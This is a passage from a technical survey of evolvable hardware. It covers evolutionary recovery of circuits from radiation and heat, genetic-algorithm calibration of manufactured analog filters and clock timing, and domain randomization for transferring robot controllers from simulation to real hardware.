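The group also damaged powered chips with an electron beam from an accelerator. The beam delivered 300 rad per second, where 1,000 rad (one krad) is ten joules of absorbed energy per kilogram. A dose of 250 krad takes 14 minutes at that rate, but the group gave it in steps over about a week and tested the circuits between steps.

| Circuit | Cumulative doses at which evolution restored it |
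|---|---|
| Switch that passes a signal unchanged | 250 krad |
| Half-wave rectifier | 100, 175 and 250 krad |
| NAND gate | 175 and 250 krad |
| Four-bit digital-to-analog converter | 175 and 250 krad |

Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary recovery of electronic circuits from radiation induced faults*, raised the total dose to 350 krad. The search restored circuits that had degraded or failed before 100 krad by resetting some of about 1,500 switches, which make up roughly half the switches in the chip's transistor cells. Stoica, Wang and colleagues (2005), in *Characterization and Recovery of Deep Sub Micron (DSM) Technologies Behavior Under Radiation*, found that function failed before 200 krad, but that re-evolution kept several functions working beyond 250 krad. The group obtained a similar result with gamma rays from cobalt-60, so the recovery does not depend on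 the type of radiation.

Evolution appears to have more than doubled the dose that some circuits could withstand, but part of the gain may have come from annealing, in which trapped charge drains away over time. At 175 krad, the recordings of the converter show the failed output at 5:02 p.m. and the recovered one at 5:24 p.m., which leaves little time for annealing. At 250 krad, the time stamps are more than 12 hours apart, unless one of them has a.m. and p.m. swapped, so annealing could have contributed to the recovery. Reloading the failed configuration after the same delay would show how much of the improvement came from annealing.

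The dose rate matters for the same reason. A spacecraft may take years to accumulate the dose that the accelerator delivered in minutes, and charge anneals throughout that time. Damage would also build up slowly in flight, so a device could re-evolve after each small decline, while its old population was still close to a working solution.

### Repairing circuits on an FPGA

The total dose of radiation a chip absorbs gradually weakens all its transistors, whereas a single energetic particle can ruin one part of it. Sometimes the particle only flips a bit in an FPGA's configuration memory, and reloading the original configuration file fixes the error. If the damage is permanent, the FPGA must be given a configuration that works around it.

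In *Evolutionary Based Techniques for Fault Tolerant Field Programmable Gate Arrays*, Larchev and Lohn of NASA's Ames Research Center tested re-evolving damaged circuits on a Xilinx Virtex FPGA. They simulated the damage by holding configuration bits at fixed values. They forced at least 10% of a circuit's lookup tables to output a constant 0 or 1, to represent broken wiring, and also held 1 to 2% of the bits inside the tables fixed. They started each search with 20 copies or versions of a circuit that had worked before the damage, filled the rest of the population with random circuits, and tested every candidate on the real FPGA.

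| Circuit | Tables with a constant output | Average best score before repair | Average best score after repair | Complete repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder for a seven-segment display | 5 | 77.9% | 99.2% | 9 of 10 runs |
| Quadrature decoder, which tracks the rotation of a wheel | 2 | 76.7% | 99.5% | 6 of 10 |
| Three-bit adder | 5 | 73.4% | 94.4% | 2 of 10 |
| Three-bit multiplier | 5 | 83.3% | 95.8% | 0 of 17 |

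The search took fewer than 2,300 tests in three of the six complete repairs of the quadrature decoder and almost 350,000 in another. The difference presumably depends on which tables the faults hit.

The multiplier's 17 failures are not fully independent, because the runs used only four different sets of faults. For one set, a run of about 21,500 generations reached 380 correct output bits out of 384, and another run ten times as long also stopped at 380. Perhaps no correct multiplier fits into what remained of the array, since the encoding allowed connections only from earlier stages to later ones. A larger array with spare tables might have helped more than a longer search.

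Larchev and Lohn suggest combining imperfect repairs with triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of a circuit vote on each output. The multipliers ended with an average of 16 wrong bits. If the three copies made their errors independently, a vote would leave about two wrong bits on average. With four wrong bits per copy, it would leave an average of 0.12, so most voted circuits would be perfect. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because some output bits of a multiplier are much harder to evolve than others and all three searches may fail on the same ones.

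Voting is more reliable when only one copy is damaged, since the system keeps giving correct outputs while evolution repairs that copy. However, it needs three times the circuitry. Evolutionary repair alone needs one processor, which can serve every FPGA on the spacecraft, so Larchev and Lohn recommend testing each circuit before launch with the faults it may suffer. Circuits that evolution repairs reliably and quickly could do without spare copies. Judging by the table, the display decoder might qualify, but the multiplier would not.

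All of this damage was simulated, and Larchev and Lohn name tests with physical faults as the next step. A lookup table with a constant output is a simple logical fault, but real damage can also slow a signal, connect two wires or cause intermittent faults. If a search scores each candidate only once, an intermittent fault can easily make that score misleading.

### Searching again, switching or covering the whole range

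Storing a configuration for each temperature band would make most of these searches unnecessary. An FPTA-2 configuration is 5,000 bits, or 625 bytes. The Moon's surface ranges from about −180 to +125 °C. If each configuration worked across a 50 °C range, seven would cover the Moon's temperatures and take up less than 5 kilobytes. Loading one takes well under a millisecond.

Re-evolving the circuit at each change would take longer, though perhaps not unacceptably so. Six changes as the temperature rises and six as it falls make 12 searches per lunar day. At 20 seconds each, the circuit would be out of action for a total of four minutes in about 30 days, which would suit a scientific instrument that can pause. The device could also save each new circuit, so after one lunar day it would have its own stored set.

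When a device stores a configuration for each temperature band, adjacent bands should overlap, and the device should switch to the hotter band's circuit at a higher temperature than it switches back. Otherwise it could flip back and forth between two circuits at a boundary. If the circuits depend on the particular chip, engineers also have to evolve them on the chip that will fly.

Radiation is harder to prepare for because its effects depend on the dose, the dose rate, annealing and the voltages on each transistor during exposure. Covering ten levels of damage in each of seven temperature bands would take 70 configurations. They would fit easily in memory, but producing them on the flight chip would require irradiating it before launch. Searching in place is most valuable for damage like this, which nobody can reproduce in advance. Stored circuits would still give the search a better starting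 point than random ones.

A single configuration that works across the whole range, if one exists, avoids switching, searching and monitoring. In *Polymorphic Electronics*, Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen show how strongly evolution can shape a circuit's response to temperature, describing a gate that acts as AND at 27 °C and as OR at 125 °C. The fitness test for such a gate has to include both temperatures, and it would become a test for robustness if it required AND at both. Neither the rectifier nor the filter experiments used such a robustness test, so they do not show that re-evolution was necessary at 230 or 280 °C.

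Digital circuits often need only one configuration across extreme temperatures. Stoica, Lacayo and colleagues report in *Re-configurable Electronics Behavior Under Extreme Thermal Environment* that both the JPL transistor arrays and a commercial Virtex-II Pro FPGA operated successfully at temperatures between −193 and +120 °C. The case for re-evolution is therefore strongest for analog circuits and for temperatures at which digital logic begins to fail.

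### The equipment that judges the circuit

As with a stored population, the processor, memory and measuring equipment have to keep working. A spacecraft could keep them in a heated or cooled box. There is good reason to leave a sensor amplifier outside the box, because it has to sit close to a sensor exposed to the environment. For many other analog circuits, protecting everything would be simpler.

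The measuring equipment also has to stay accurate. If the converter that reads the output gave values 5% too high when hot, evolution would favour an amplifier with about 5% too little gain, and the measurements would show a perfect recovery. Measuring a stable reference voltage would reveal the error, but the source of that voltage has to withstand the same conditions or be kept in the protected box.

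Testing a circuit also requires known input signals, so the device has to interrupt its work, as a device with a stored population does. Two arrays could alternate, with one in service while the other evolves, but this doubles the hardware. The second array must have a new circuit ready before the first one fails, so the search has to start at the first sign of decline.

Tests also show recovery only for the signals they use. For example, a rectifier that the group evolved at 2 kHz did not work above 10 kHz. A search that runs unsupervised on a distant spacecraft needs a complete specification before launch, because no engineer will be there to notice faults that the test missed.

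A circuit that passes every test may still not last. Keymeulen and colleagues point out that failure rates and lifetimes are the real limits at high temperatures. Their experiments show that a circuit can work at 280 °C, but not how long the chip would survive there. They recommend combining reconfiguration with materials better suited to heat, such as silicon carbide.

### From rewiring transistors to adjusting amplifiers

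JPL's later devices gave the search less freedom. In *Self-Reconfigurable Analog Array Integrated Circuit Architecture for Space Applications*, Keymeulen, Stoica and colleagues (2008) write that designers of digital space electronics can use FPGAs, but analog designers have no equally flexible device and must pay for custom chips. The array was meant to fill that gap with a variety of ready-made analog cells and a way to correct them at extreme temperatures.

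*Temperature Tolerant Evolvable Systems Utilizing FPGA Boards and Bias-Controlled Amplifiers* describes a related system in which a processor detects degradation and resets the switches. In such arrays, amplifiers and filters keep their basic design, and the controller can also adjust their bias voltages, which set the operating currents of their transistors. If heat lowers an amplifier's gain, a new bias voltage may restore it without rewiring. Adjusting the bias leaves far fewer settings to search, and an engineer can understand the result. Manufacturers can tune new chips in a similar way.

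The later work also exposed the controller to the stress. One version used a commercial FPGA and data converters to restore the functions of an analog array while both the array and its controller operated between −180 and +120 °C. This addresses the most obvious weakness of the hot-air experiments, although the maximum temperature was much lower.

As of 2026, there is no public record of a spacecraft re-evolving one of its own circuits in flight. Ordinary parts can also tolerate conditions beyond their ratings, at least in the cold. After improving the voltage regulators and other surrounding circuits, engineers have run commercial-type FPGAs at 4 kelvin (−269 °C), where their logic was faster than at room temperature. A fixed digital design that works at that temperature has little need for repair by evolution.

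## Calibrating each manufactured chip with a genetic algorithm

Adjusting an amplifier's bias can correct manufacturing differences as well as later changes caused by heat. Engineers design the circuit in the usual way and add adjustable elements, such as amplifiers with variable operating currents. After each chip is made, a genetic algorithm, a common kind of evolutionary algorithm, searches for settings that make the chip meet its specification. The algorithm doesn't change the wiring, so the engineers still know how the circuit works.

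The settings are meant to be specific to each chip, but the procedure has to be portable, because a manufacturer must be able to run it on any chip from the production line. Settings are best left on the chip they were found for. Suppose an amplifier's gain differs from its design value by a random error with a standard deviation of 5%, independent from chip to chip. Calibration cancels the error on chip A. If someone copies A's settings to chip B, the remaining error is B's own error minus A's, which has a standard deviation of about 7% (5% × √2), so chip B would usually do better with the designer's original settings. This error is still mild compared with the failure of the evolved iCE40 oscillator on other boards.

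Manufacturers already adjusted some analog chips by hand. Murakawa's doctoral thesis on evolvable hardware, *進化型ハードウェアに関する研究*, describes laser trimming, in which a technician burns away part of a resistor to change its value. This takes skilled workers and does not suit mass production. AIST Today (2003), the magazine of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, reports that adjustment time grows exponentially with the number of adjustment points. A genetic algorithm removes the manual work and can find a good combination of settings without trying them all.

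### A filter for mobile telephones

Murakawa, Tetsuya Higuchi and colleagues applied the method to the intermediate-frequency filter of a mobile telephone. A receiver shifts the signal it wants to a fixed intermediate frequency, and the filter then removes signals at other frequencies. The filter consists of capacitors and amplifiers that turn a voltage into a current. Each stage has a characteristic frequency of

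f = g / (2πC)

where C is the capacitance and g, the transconductance, is the amplifier's output current per volt of input. If g comes out 5% too low and C 5% too high, a stage meant for 455 kHz, a common intermediate frequency, ends up at about 412 kHz. A filter with that error in every stage would miss a telephone channel 30 kHz wide altogether.

Changing an amplifier's operating current changes g, so about 10% more transconductance would correct this error. In practice each stage has its own error, and the response of the whole filter depends on all the stages together. The genotype therefore lists a setting for each adjustable current. A suitable measure of error is

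E = Σ wᵢ |Gᵢ − Gᵢ*|

where Gᵢ is the gain measured at test frequency i, Gᵢ* is the gain that the specification requires there, and wᵢ is the weight given to that frequency. Fitness rises as E falls, and the search can stop as soon as the filter meets its specification.

In simulations, the algorithm brought 95% of filters within the specification. Of the manufactured chips, 97% met it after a few seconds of calibration each. The new filter took up 63% less area and used 26% less power than commercial products with the same process and filter structure. In an earlier comparison with commercial products, the savings were 60% in area and 38% in power.

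Much of the saving in area probably comes from using smaller components. By the rule for transistor sizes, shrinking every component to 37% of its former area would make its random deviations about 1.6 times as large, and calibration makes that extra variation acceptable. A filter with large components might reach a similar yield without calibration, so the size and power figures are better evidence of the method's value than the yield alone.

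The same group tuned a microwave circuit that suppresses the image, an unwanted signal that a receiver would otherwise shift to the same intermediate frequency as the wanted one. The circuit splits the signal into two paths so that the image cancels when they recombine. Kasai, Sakanashi and colleagues report in *Application of Evolvable Hardware Technique for a Microwave Circuit* that engineers achieved an image rejection of 55 decibels by hand, a power ratio of about 320,000, while the genetic algorithm reached 69.7 decibels, or about 9.3 million.

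For a circuit of this kind, the rejection ratio is roughly 4/(ε² + φ²), where ε is the relative difference in amplitude between the paths and φ is their phase error in radians. With no phase error, 55 decibels requires the amplitudes to match within about 0.36%, and 69.7 decibels requires about 0.07%. If drift in one path later added 0.3 percentage points to the amplitude mismatch, rejection would fall back to about 55 decibels, the level the engineers had reached.

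### Delaying the clock at individual registers

Manufacturing variation also upsets the timing of digital chips. The clock signal reaches some flip-flops earlier than others, and the logic between them is faster in some places than in others. According to AIST Today, 180-nanometre chips varied mainly from one chip to another. AIST expected gates on the same 90-nanometre chip to differ greatly, so that a general safety margin would no longer be enough.

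Takahashi, Kasai and colleagues (2004), in *Post-fabrication clock-timing adjustment using genetic algorithms*, correct these errors with programmable delays in the clock lines. A delayed clock gives slow logic more time to finish, but it leaves less time for the logic that follows. The rule for a path from flip-flop i to flip-flop j is

D ≤ T + dⱼ − dᵢ

where D is the time the signal takes, T is the clock period, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the two clock delays.

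*Speeding Up Technique for Post-fabrication Clock-timing Adjustment of Digital LSIs* (Susa, Murakawa and colleagues, 2007) illustrates the idea with three blocks of logic between four registers (groups of flip-flops). Block B needs 100 picoseconds (ps), so without any delays the clock period must be at least 100 ps. The table shows the effect of cutting the period to 90 ps.

| Block | Time needed | Time available without delays | Time available with register 3 delayed by 10 ps |
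|---|---|---|---|
| A, from register 1 to 2 | 90 ps | 90 ps | 90 ps |
| B, from register 2 to 3 | 100 ps | 90 ps (fails) | 100 ps |
| C, from register 3 to 4 | 80 ps | 90 ps | 80 ps |

The delay lets the whole circuit run 11% faster without changing any gate. Block C loses the 10 ps it had to spare. The circuit cannot run any faster unless the clock at register 1 or 4 also moves, because the three blocks need 270 ps in total, which is exactly three periods of 90 ps.

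A delay can also be too long. If a new value takes less than 10 ps to get through the fastest route in block B, it reaches register 3 before the delayed clock tick, and the register stores it one cycle too early.

The genetic algorithm can find good clock delays using only a functional test, which feeds known inputs to the chip and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Calculating the delays directly would require measuring every path delay on every finished chip, which would take too much time and money.

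AIST (2003) reports results for two kinds of test chip designed for 1 GHz. One was a memory-test pattern generator with an arithmetic unit and had 44 adjustable flip-flops, and the other was a multiplier with 52. Calibration took less than a second and raised the clock frequency by up to 25%.

AIST also used calibration to lower the supply voltage. A lower voltage slows the gates, but well-chosen clock delays let the slowest paths finish in time. The group cut the supply from 1.2 to 0.8 volts and measured a 54% reduction in power, close to the 56% predicted by the rule that power is proportional to the square of the voltage. The extra time a path gains from these delays can go toward a lower voltage or a faster clock, so more of one means less of the other.

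Takahashi, Kasai and colleagues also report in *A Post-Silicon Clock Timing Adjustment Using Genetic Algorithms* that the lower voltage did not change the yield, and that designing a memory controller took 21% less time in an experiment. Engineers can finish sooner if they expect calibration to correct small timing errors. The time saved on other chips could be quite different, since the experiment covered only one design.

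### Choosing which clocks to adjust

Adding a delay to every flip-flop becomes impractical on a larger chip. Susa and colleagues studied an image-compression circuit with about 30,000 gates and 1,031 flip-flops, designed to run at 200 MHz and 1.0 volt. With 16 settings per delay, 1,031 delays have about 10¹²⁴¹ combinations, compared with about 10⁵³ for 44 delays. The group wanted to calibrate each chip in a few seconds, which allowed only 3,000 functional tests at an estimated millisecond each.

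To shorten the search, they adjusted only the flip-flops at the ends of the paths with the least time to spare, using delays that design software had already estimated for every path. Because most manufacturing errors are small, they also drew the first settings from a normal distribution centred on the design value. The earlier method drew them evenly from the whole range.

The population held 50 lists of delays, and a list's fitness was the share of output flip-flops that received correct data. At each step, the algorithm picked two parents at random, mixed their delays and added random changes to produce two offspring. The best two of these four lists went back into the population. The search ended when a list scored 1.0 or after 3,000 tests.

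The table gives the yield among 100 simulated chips. Both calibrated versions adjusted 300 flip-flops.

| Operating condition | Before calibration | Starting settings spread evenly | Starting settings near the design values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 MHz at 1.0 volt | Almost 0% | About 15% | About 90% |
| 200 MHz at 0.85 volts | About 5% | About 80% | 100% |

Adjusting all 1,031 flip-flops with the earlier method barely improved the yield, because 3,000 tests were too few for such a large search. With only 100 adjustable flip-flops, the better starting settings made little difference, probably because some slow paths had no adjustable delay to correct them. An engineer therefore has to find a suitable number of adjustable flip-flops for each design, and simulating one trial for this circuit took about 14 hours.

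At the same yield, calibration allowed a clock about 10% faster or a voltage about 5% lower, which would save roughly 10% of the power. These gains are smaller than those on the two earlier chips, and the simulation may slightly overstate them because it checks only whether data arrive too late. A setting that lets data arrive too early would pass in the simulation but fail on a chip. The group later manufactured this circuit with all 1,031 delays and measured a power saving of more than 15%, so the method works on real hardware of this size.

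Calibrating a million chips at three seconds each would occupy one tester for about 35 days. A manufacturer can reduce this time by first testing each chip with no added delays and calibrating only the ones that fail. The delay circuits take up area on every chip, including those that don't need them, so calibration saves money only if the gain from higher yield exceeds the cost of the larger chip and the longer test.

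### Chips that pass calibration and fail later

Some of the real chips that the group calibrated ran unreliably afterwards. In *Post-fabrication Clock-timing Adjustment for Digital LSIs Ensuring Operational Timing Margins*, Susa, Murakawa and colleagues (2009) suspect that changes in supply voltage and temperature were the cause. The original search stopped at the first setting that passed, whether or not that setting left any timing margin. In the three-block example, a 1% slowdown in block B or C would cause an error. As in other noisy searches, an unreliable setting could also pass its single test by luck.

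The 2009 method calibrates in two stages. Each candidate setting gets one functional test until one passes, and after that a candidate has to pass ten tests. Poor settings fail quickly, so testing them ten times early in the run would waste time. The manufacturer also calibrates at a higher clock frequency than the chip will use, which leaves a margin for later changes.

Susa and colleagues simulated the image-compression circuit again, with a 5% manufacturing error that stayed fixed for each chip and a further 1% error that changed with every test. They allowed at most 5,000 tests per chip. When finished chips had to pass ten more tests, the original method produced hardly more working chips than no calibration. Testing every candidate ten times from the start helped somewhat, but the limit then allowed only 500 candidates. The staged method gave the highest yield.

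The group measured the remaining weakness by lowering each calibrated chip's clock frequency until it passed 1,000 tests without an error. Chips from the staged search needed an average reduction of 1.9 MHz, with a standard deviation of 1.1 MHz, while chips from the original search needed 3.4 MHz, with a standard deviation of 1.9 MHz. Adding six standard deviations to each average gives recommended margins of 8.5 MHz for the staged search and 14.8 MHz for the original.

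To sell a chip for use at 180 MHz, a manufacturer would thus calibrate it at 188.5 MHz. If heat lengthened all the chip's logic and clock delays by the same proportion, it would tolerate an increase of about 4.7%. That may not cover a wide temperature range. The simulated disturbances were also independent from path to path, unlike the effects of heat. The manufacturer would need to measure calibrated chips while hot, and at the lowest supply voltage they will meet in use.

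Factory tests cannot account for the changes that ageing later causes in a chip. Murakawa's scheme calibrates each chip once, when it is made, or at most very rarely. To recalibrate the chip in use, a device would need its own substitute for the factory tester. A telephone could perhaps take a few seconds to recalibrate when switched on, but it would have to keep the old settings in case the new ones were worse.

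To handle changes in temperature, the factory could store a separate set of delays for each temperature band, but each set requires another calibration. With five bands, the three-second searches would take 15 seconds in total, plus the time the chip takes to heat or cool.

### Adjustable transistors

The PAnDA chip from the University of York allows adjustment at a lower level. *Overcoming Faults using Evolution on the PAnDA Architecture* (Campos, Lawson and colleagues) describes transistors whose effective width can change after manufacture. Each adjustable transistor consists of seven ordinary ones in parallel, with switches that turn them on or off individually. Its total width ranges from 120 to 1,140 nanometres. A block of these transistors, configured by 144 bits, forms a logic gate.

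A wider transistor can make up for a high threshold voltage. By the square-law formula for transistor current, raising the threshold from 0.45 to 0.50 volts cuts the current at a gate voltage of 1 volt by about 17%. Increasing the width by 21%, from 380 to about 460 nanometres, restores the current. As in Hilder's gates, the extra width increases power use and reduces speed.

Campos and colleagues studied a broken transistor and left ordinary variation to later work. They evolved a three-input NAND gate in SPICE, then forced one of its transistors to conduct permanently, which destroyed the gate's function and greatly increased its power consumption. They ran the search again, and after 50 generations of 116 candidates it found gates that worked despite the fault, with speed and power consumption close to the original gate's. The fastest used wide transistors, and the one with the lowest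 power consumption used narrow ones. They also tested the method on a second kind of gate.

Early versions of the fitness test let useless circuits score well. A three-input NAND gate should output 1 for seven of its eight input combinations, so a circuit that always output 1 scored almost perfectly. Other circuits left the output disconnected, and charge left over from the previous input often happened to give the right answer. The group fixed both problems by ordering the inputs so that the correct output changed at every step and measuring how far the output voltage was from its target.

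These results show that the architecture gives a search useful freedom to repair a gate, but they come from simulations of a severe fault. Calibration for variation instead has to correct small errors in every transistor at once. With 144 bits per block, a chip with many blocks would also need something like the timing analysis used for clock delays to focus the search on the gates that matter most.

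### Analog chips for neural networks

Analog chips that run neural networks have far more values to calibrate. Such a chip can store each weight, the strength of a connection, as an electrical conductance. Applying a voltage across the conductance produces a current equal to their product, so the chip can multiply an input by a weight. Variation between devices changes the weights, and amplifier and converter errors further distort the results.

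One remedy is hardware-in-the-loop training. The chip runs the network on an example, and a computer compares the output with the correct answer. Using an approximate model of the chip, the computer estimates the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with each weight. It then adjusts the weights and loads them back onto the chip. Because the outputs come from the real device, training can compensate for deviations that the model leaves out. The Heidelberg group that built a transistor array for evolution has used this method to train its later neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells with analog circuits.

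Gradients suit this task because they show which way to adjust every weight after each pass. A functional test gives a genetic algorithm only one score for the whole set, which was enough for 300 clock delays but would provide very little guidance for a million weights. A genetic algorithm is still useful for choices that have no gradient, such as whether to include a component. Murakawa combined the two approaches in a digital neural-network chip that could adapt while running. A genetic algorithm chose the number and type of its artificial neurons, and gradient descent adjusted their parameters. The genetic algorithm also replaced part of the population with random candidates so the search could still respond when conditions changed.

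Like a calibrated filter's settings, weights trained on one analog chip can work poorly on another, because corrections for one chip's errors can add to the other's. Training every chip from the beginning would avoid this but could take far longer than the few seconds available on a production line. A manufacturer could instead train one shared set of weights and then briefly train each chip further. The time this adds per chip depends on how much accuracy the shared weights lose on a new chip and how many examples are needed to recover it.

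## Domain randomization compared with testing under varied conditions

Roboticists also have to make a controller work on hardware it has never run on. Training a neural network to control a robot can take millions of trials, which would be slow on a real machine and might damage it, so researchers often train the network in a simulator. The simulated masses, friction and delays differ from the real ones, and the controller can come to depend on the simulator's errors. Roboticists call the resulting drop in performance on the real robot the reality gap.

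Domain randomization trains the controller in many slightly different simulators, so that no single set of errors is reliable enough to exploit. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) gives the objective in this form:

maximize over θ: E[ J(π_θ; ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

Here π_θ is the policy, the rule by which the controller chooses its actions, and θ is the set of network weights that training adjusts. Each ξ is one set of simulator parameters drawn from the distribution p, and J is the policy's expected total reward in a simulation with those parameters. Like a circuit's mean fitness, this objective can be high despite rare failures.

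### Jakobi's minimal simulations

The idea of domain randomization is older than the term. Jakobi (1997) argued in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* that a simulation can be very crude as long as evolution cannot exploit its errors. He divided a simulation into a base set and implementation aspects. The base set contains the interactions between robot and environment that a controller may rely on, such as a distance sensor's response to a wall. The implementation aspects are everything else the program needs to run, none of which has a basis in reality.

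Jakobi varied the base set slightly from trial to trial, by roughly as much as the model might be wrong, so that controllers had to tolerate the model's errors. He varied the implementation aspects so much that any controller relying on them would fail in some trials. Fitness was the average over several trials, which favoured controllers that ignored those aspects.

Adding noise within each trial is not enough to make evolved controllers work on a real robot. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey had earlier given a simulated robot more noise than the real one had (*Noise and The Reality Gap*). Because the extra noise was present in every trial, some controllers evolved to rely on it, and they did well in simulation but failed on the real robot. A circuit can similarly come to depend on a quirk that all its test chips share.

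Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. It had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. His simulator had no junction. It moved the robot from one straight corridor into the middle of another, which left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze had an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that part of the wall unreliable from trial to trial.

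The program had about 300 lines of code and simulated 17 months of robot time in around four hours. One of the evolved networks then made the correct turn in all 60 trials on the real robot. Twenty of those trials took place in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than the 13 to 23 cm corridors in the simulation.

In a harder task, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square. Other researchers had already evolved controllers for this on the real robot. These controllers were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting but failed completely under flickering lamps. Physical testing had made them depend on the laboratory's lighting, much as testing on one chip can make a circuit depend on that chip.

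Jakobi's simulation assumed only that a camera pixel reads between 0 and 13 when it points at a black wall and 14 or 15 at a white shape. In each trial, the simulation varied the readings within those limits in a different way. The resulting controller succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials under the flickering lamps.

The improvement came from a change of network as well as from the simulation. Jakobi first tried the type of network used in the earlier experiments, but it never evolved to cope with so much variation, so he switched to another. Requiring more robustness than a controller can provide may leave the search without a solution.

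### Random images and random physics

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to vision by training a network only on simulated images to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. Each simulated image had random lighting, a slightly different camera position, and up to ten other objects on the table. The surfaces had random colours, gradients or checks, with no attempt at realism.

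On real images, the network's average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot that used its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 sets of textures. Leaving out the other objects during training raised the error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, while leaving out random pixel noise made almost no difference. Varying the things that differ in use therefore matters, and noise is a poor substitute for it.

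Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomized the physics instead. Their robot arm had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target. They varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm (from a quarter to four times its default), the friction of the puck and the delay between actions. One training cycle works as follows:

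1. The program draws a target for the puck and a set of simulator parameters.
2. It runs the policy for one episode of about four seconds. Masses and friction stay fixed during the episode, while sensor noise and the delay between actions change at every step.
3. It stores the episode together with its parameters.
4. It picks stored episodes to learn from. In most cases it replaces the original target with a position the puck actually reached, which turns a failure into an example of success.
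5. It updates a critic, a network that predicts future reward, and adjusts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. The critic receives the true simulator parameters, but the policy does not, because nobody can supply them on the real robot.

Training took about a million episodes, or eight hours on 100 processor cores. The same episodes on one real arm would have taken at least 46 days. The table shows how the finished policies performed. Its real-robot counts are calculated from the published percentages.

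| Policy | Success in randomized simulations | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, trained without randomization | 51% | 0 of 10 |
| No memory, trained with randomization | 83% | 8 of 12 |
| Given its last eight states and actions | 87% | 14 of 20 |
| With a learned memory | 91% | 25 of 28 |

The policy trained without randomization succeeded in half the randomized simulations but never on the real arm, so the arm must have been harder for it than a typical simulation. A score in randomized simulation therefore does not reliably predict performance on real hardware, at least for a fragile policy.

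Peng and colleagues also held some parameters fixed while training the policy with memory. Real-world success fell from 89% to 29% with a fixed delay between actions and to 25% without sensor noise. With fixed masses for the parts of the arm, it fell only to 64%. An engineer who varied only the obvious mechanical properties would have missed the two parameters that mattered most. With everything randomized, the policy still succeeded in 91% of trials after the researchers stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, a change the simulator had never included.

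### Ranges that widen during training

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's attempt to set randomization ranges automatically instead of by hand. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the trained policy had to carry them out with a five-fingered hand.

Each parameter starts at a single value, measured on the real hand where possible. The program regularly picks one parameter, sets it to one end of its current range and draws the others at random. If the policy does well enough in a series of these tests, the program moves that end outwards by a fixed step, and if it does badly, the program moves the end inwards. Training continues throughout on values drawn at random from the current ranges, so the task becomes harder only as the policy improves.

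The same procedure could reduce the number of conditions tested in a hardware search. Thompson's operational envelope had seven dimensions, each with an upper and a lower limit, which makes 14 limits but 128 ways to combine them. A search could hold one dimension at a limit, draw the others at random, and widen the envelope one limit at a time. It might miss a failure that occurs only when several dimensions reach their limits together.

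The policy for the cube accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months, on 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. Besides randomizing the simulation, the group measured how the real hand's joints moved and corrected the simulator to match, which improved performance significantly.

### Why a controller with memory can adapt

A policy without memory responds the same way whenever its sensors give the same readings. If a puck lies 20 cm from its target, the policy pushes equally hard on a slippery table and a rough one. A policy with memory can estimate the friction by comparing its previous push with the distance the puck moved, then adjust its next push without any change to its weights.

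Peng and colleagues built this into the network as an internal state that summarizes past observations and actions. The network learns to store whatever helps it earn more reward across the random simulations, without being trained to estimate friction or mass. Akkaya and colleagues found clear signs of such adaptation in the robot hand, and Chen and Hu (2021) also stress the importance of memory in their theoretical analysis, *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. The direct evidence from the pushing task is weaker than the percentages suggest, because two more successes in 12 trials would have raised the memoryless policy to 83%, close to the 89% of the policy with memory.

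Most evolved circuits cannot adapt in this way. A loop-free logic circuit has no memory and little need for it. An analog filter does need to adapt, but its settings stay fixed until someone recalibrates it.

Feedback gives a circuit an internal state, but the state is useful only if the inputs carry information about the current conditions. A tone discriminator could in principle get that information from the tones. Its internal delays may drift with temperature, but one tone always has ten times the frequency of the other. A circuit that kept a record of both could compare each new tone with them instead of relying on an absolute delay. To evolve such a circuit, the fitness test would have to play several tones in a row under each condition without a reset, and score only the later outputs.

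### How wide the ranges should be

Researchers still choose many randomization ranges by judgement. *SimVLA* (2026), which covers a mobile robot in a kitchen, draws object masses from 0.1 to 0.5 kg and tilts the camera by up to 5 degrees. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the camera only slightly around its measured position, but uses 957 textures and 920 lighting conditions. It states that its ranges were not tuned extensively. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) widens its ranges in stages because large ones can prevent training from settling on a policy.

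Recent tests on real robots confirm that some variation helps. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports low success after training on unvaried simulations. Varying camera position and table height helped more than varying lighting or background, and varying everything at once worked best.

*AffordSim* (2026) measures the effect of widening the range of starting positions used in training. The robot had to put a banana on a plate, and in the real tests the starting positions lay within a 10 cm window. The best controller succeeded in 10% of trials when trained without variation in position. It succeeded in 30% with a 10 cm training window, 40% with 15 cm, 50% with 20 cm and 40% with 30 cm. Training on a somewhat wider window than the robot would meet seems to have helped, but each figure comes from only ten trials, so the drop at 30 cm is just one more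 failure. The wider windows also had more training examples, from 300 at 10 cm to 2,700 at 30 cm.

Very wide ranges can make a policy too cautious. A robot that must handle both ice and rubber flooring may walk slowly on each, although it could walk quickly on rubber if it knew which surface it was on. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* warns that such policies may still fail in use, and that a range containing the true value helps little if the distribution almost never produces values near it.

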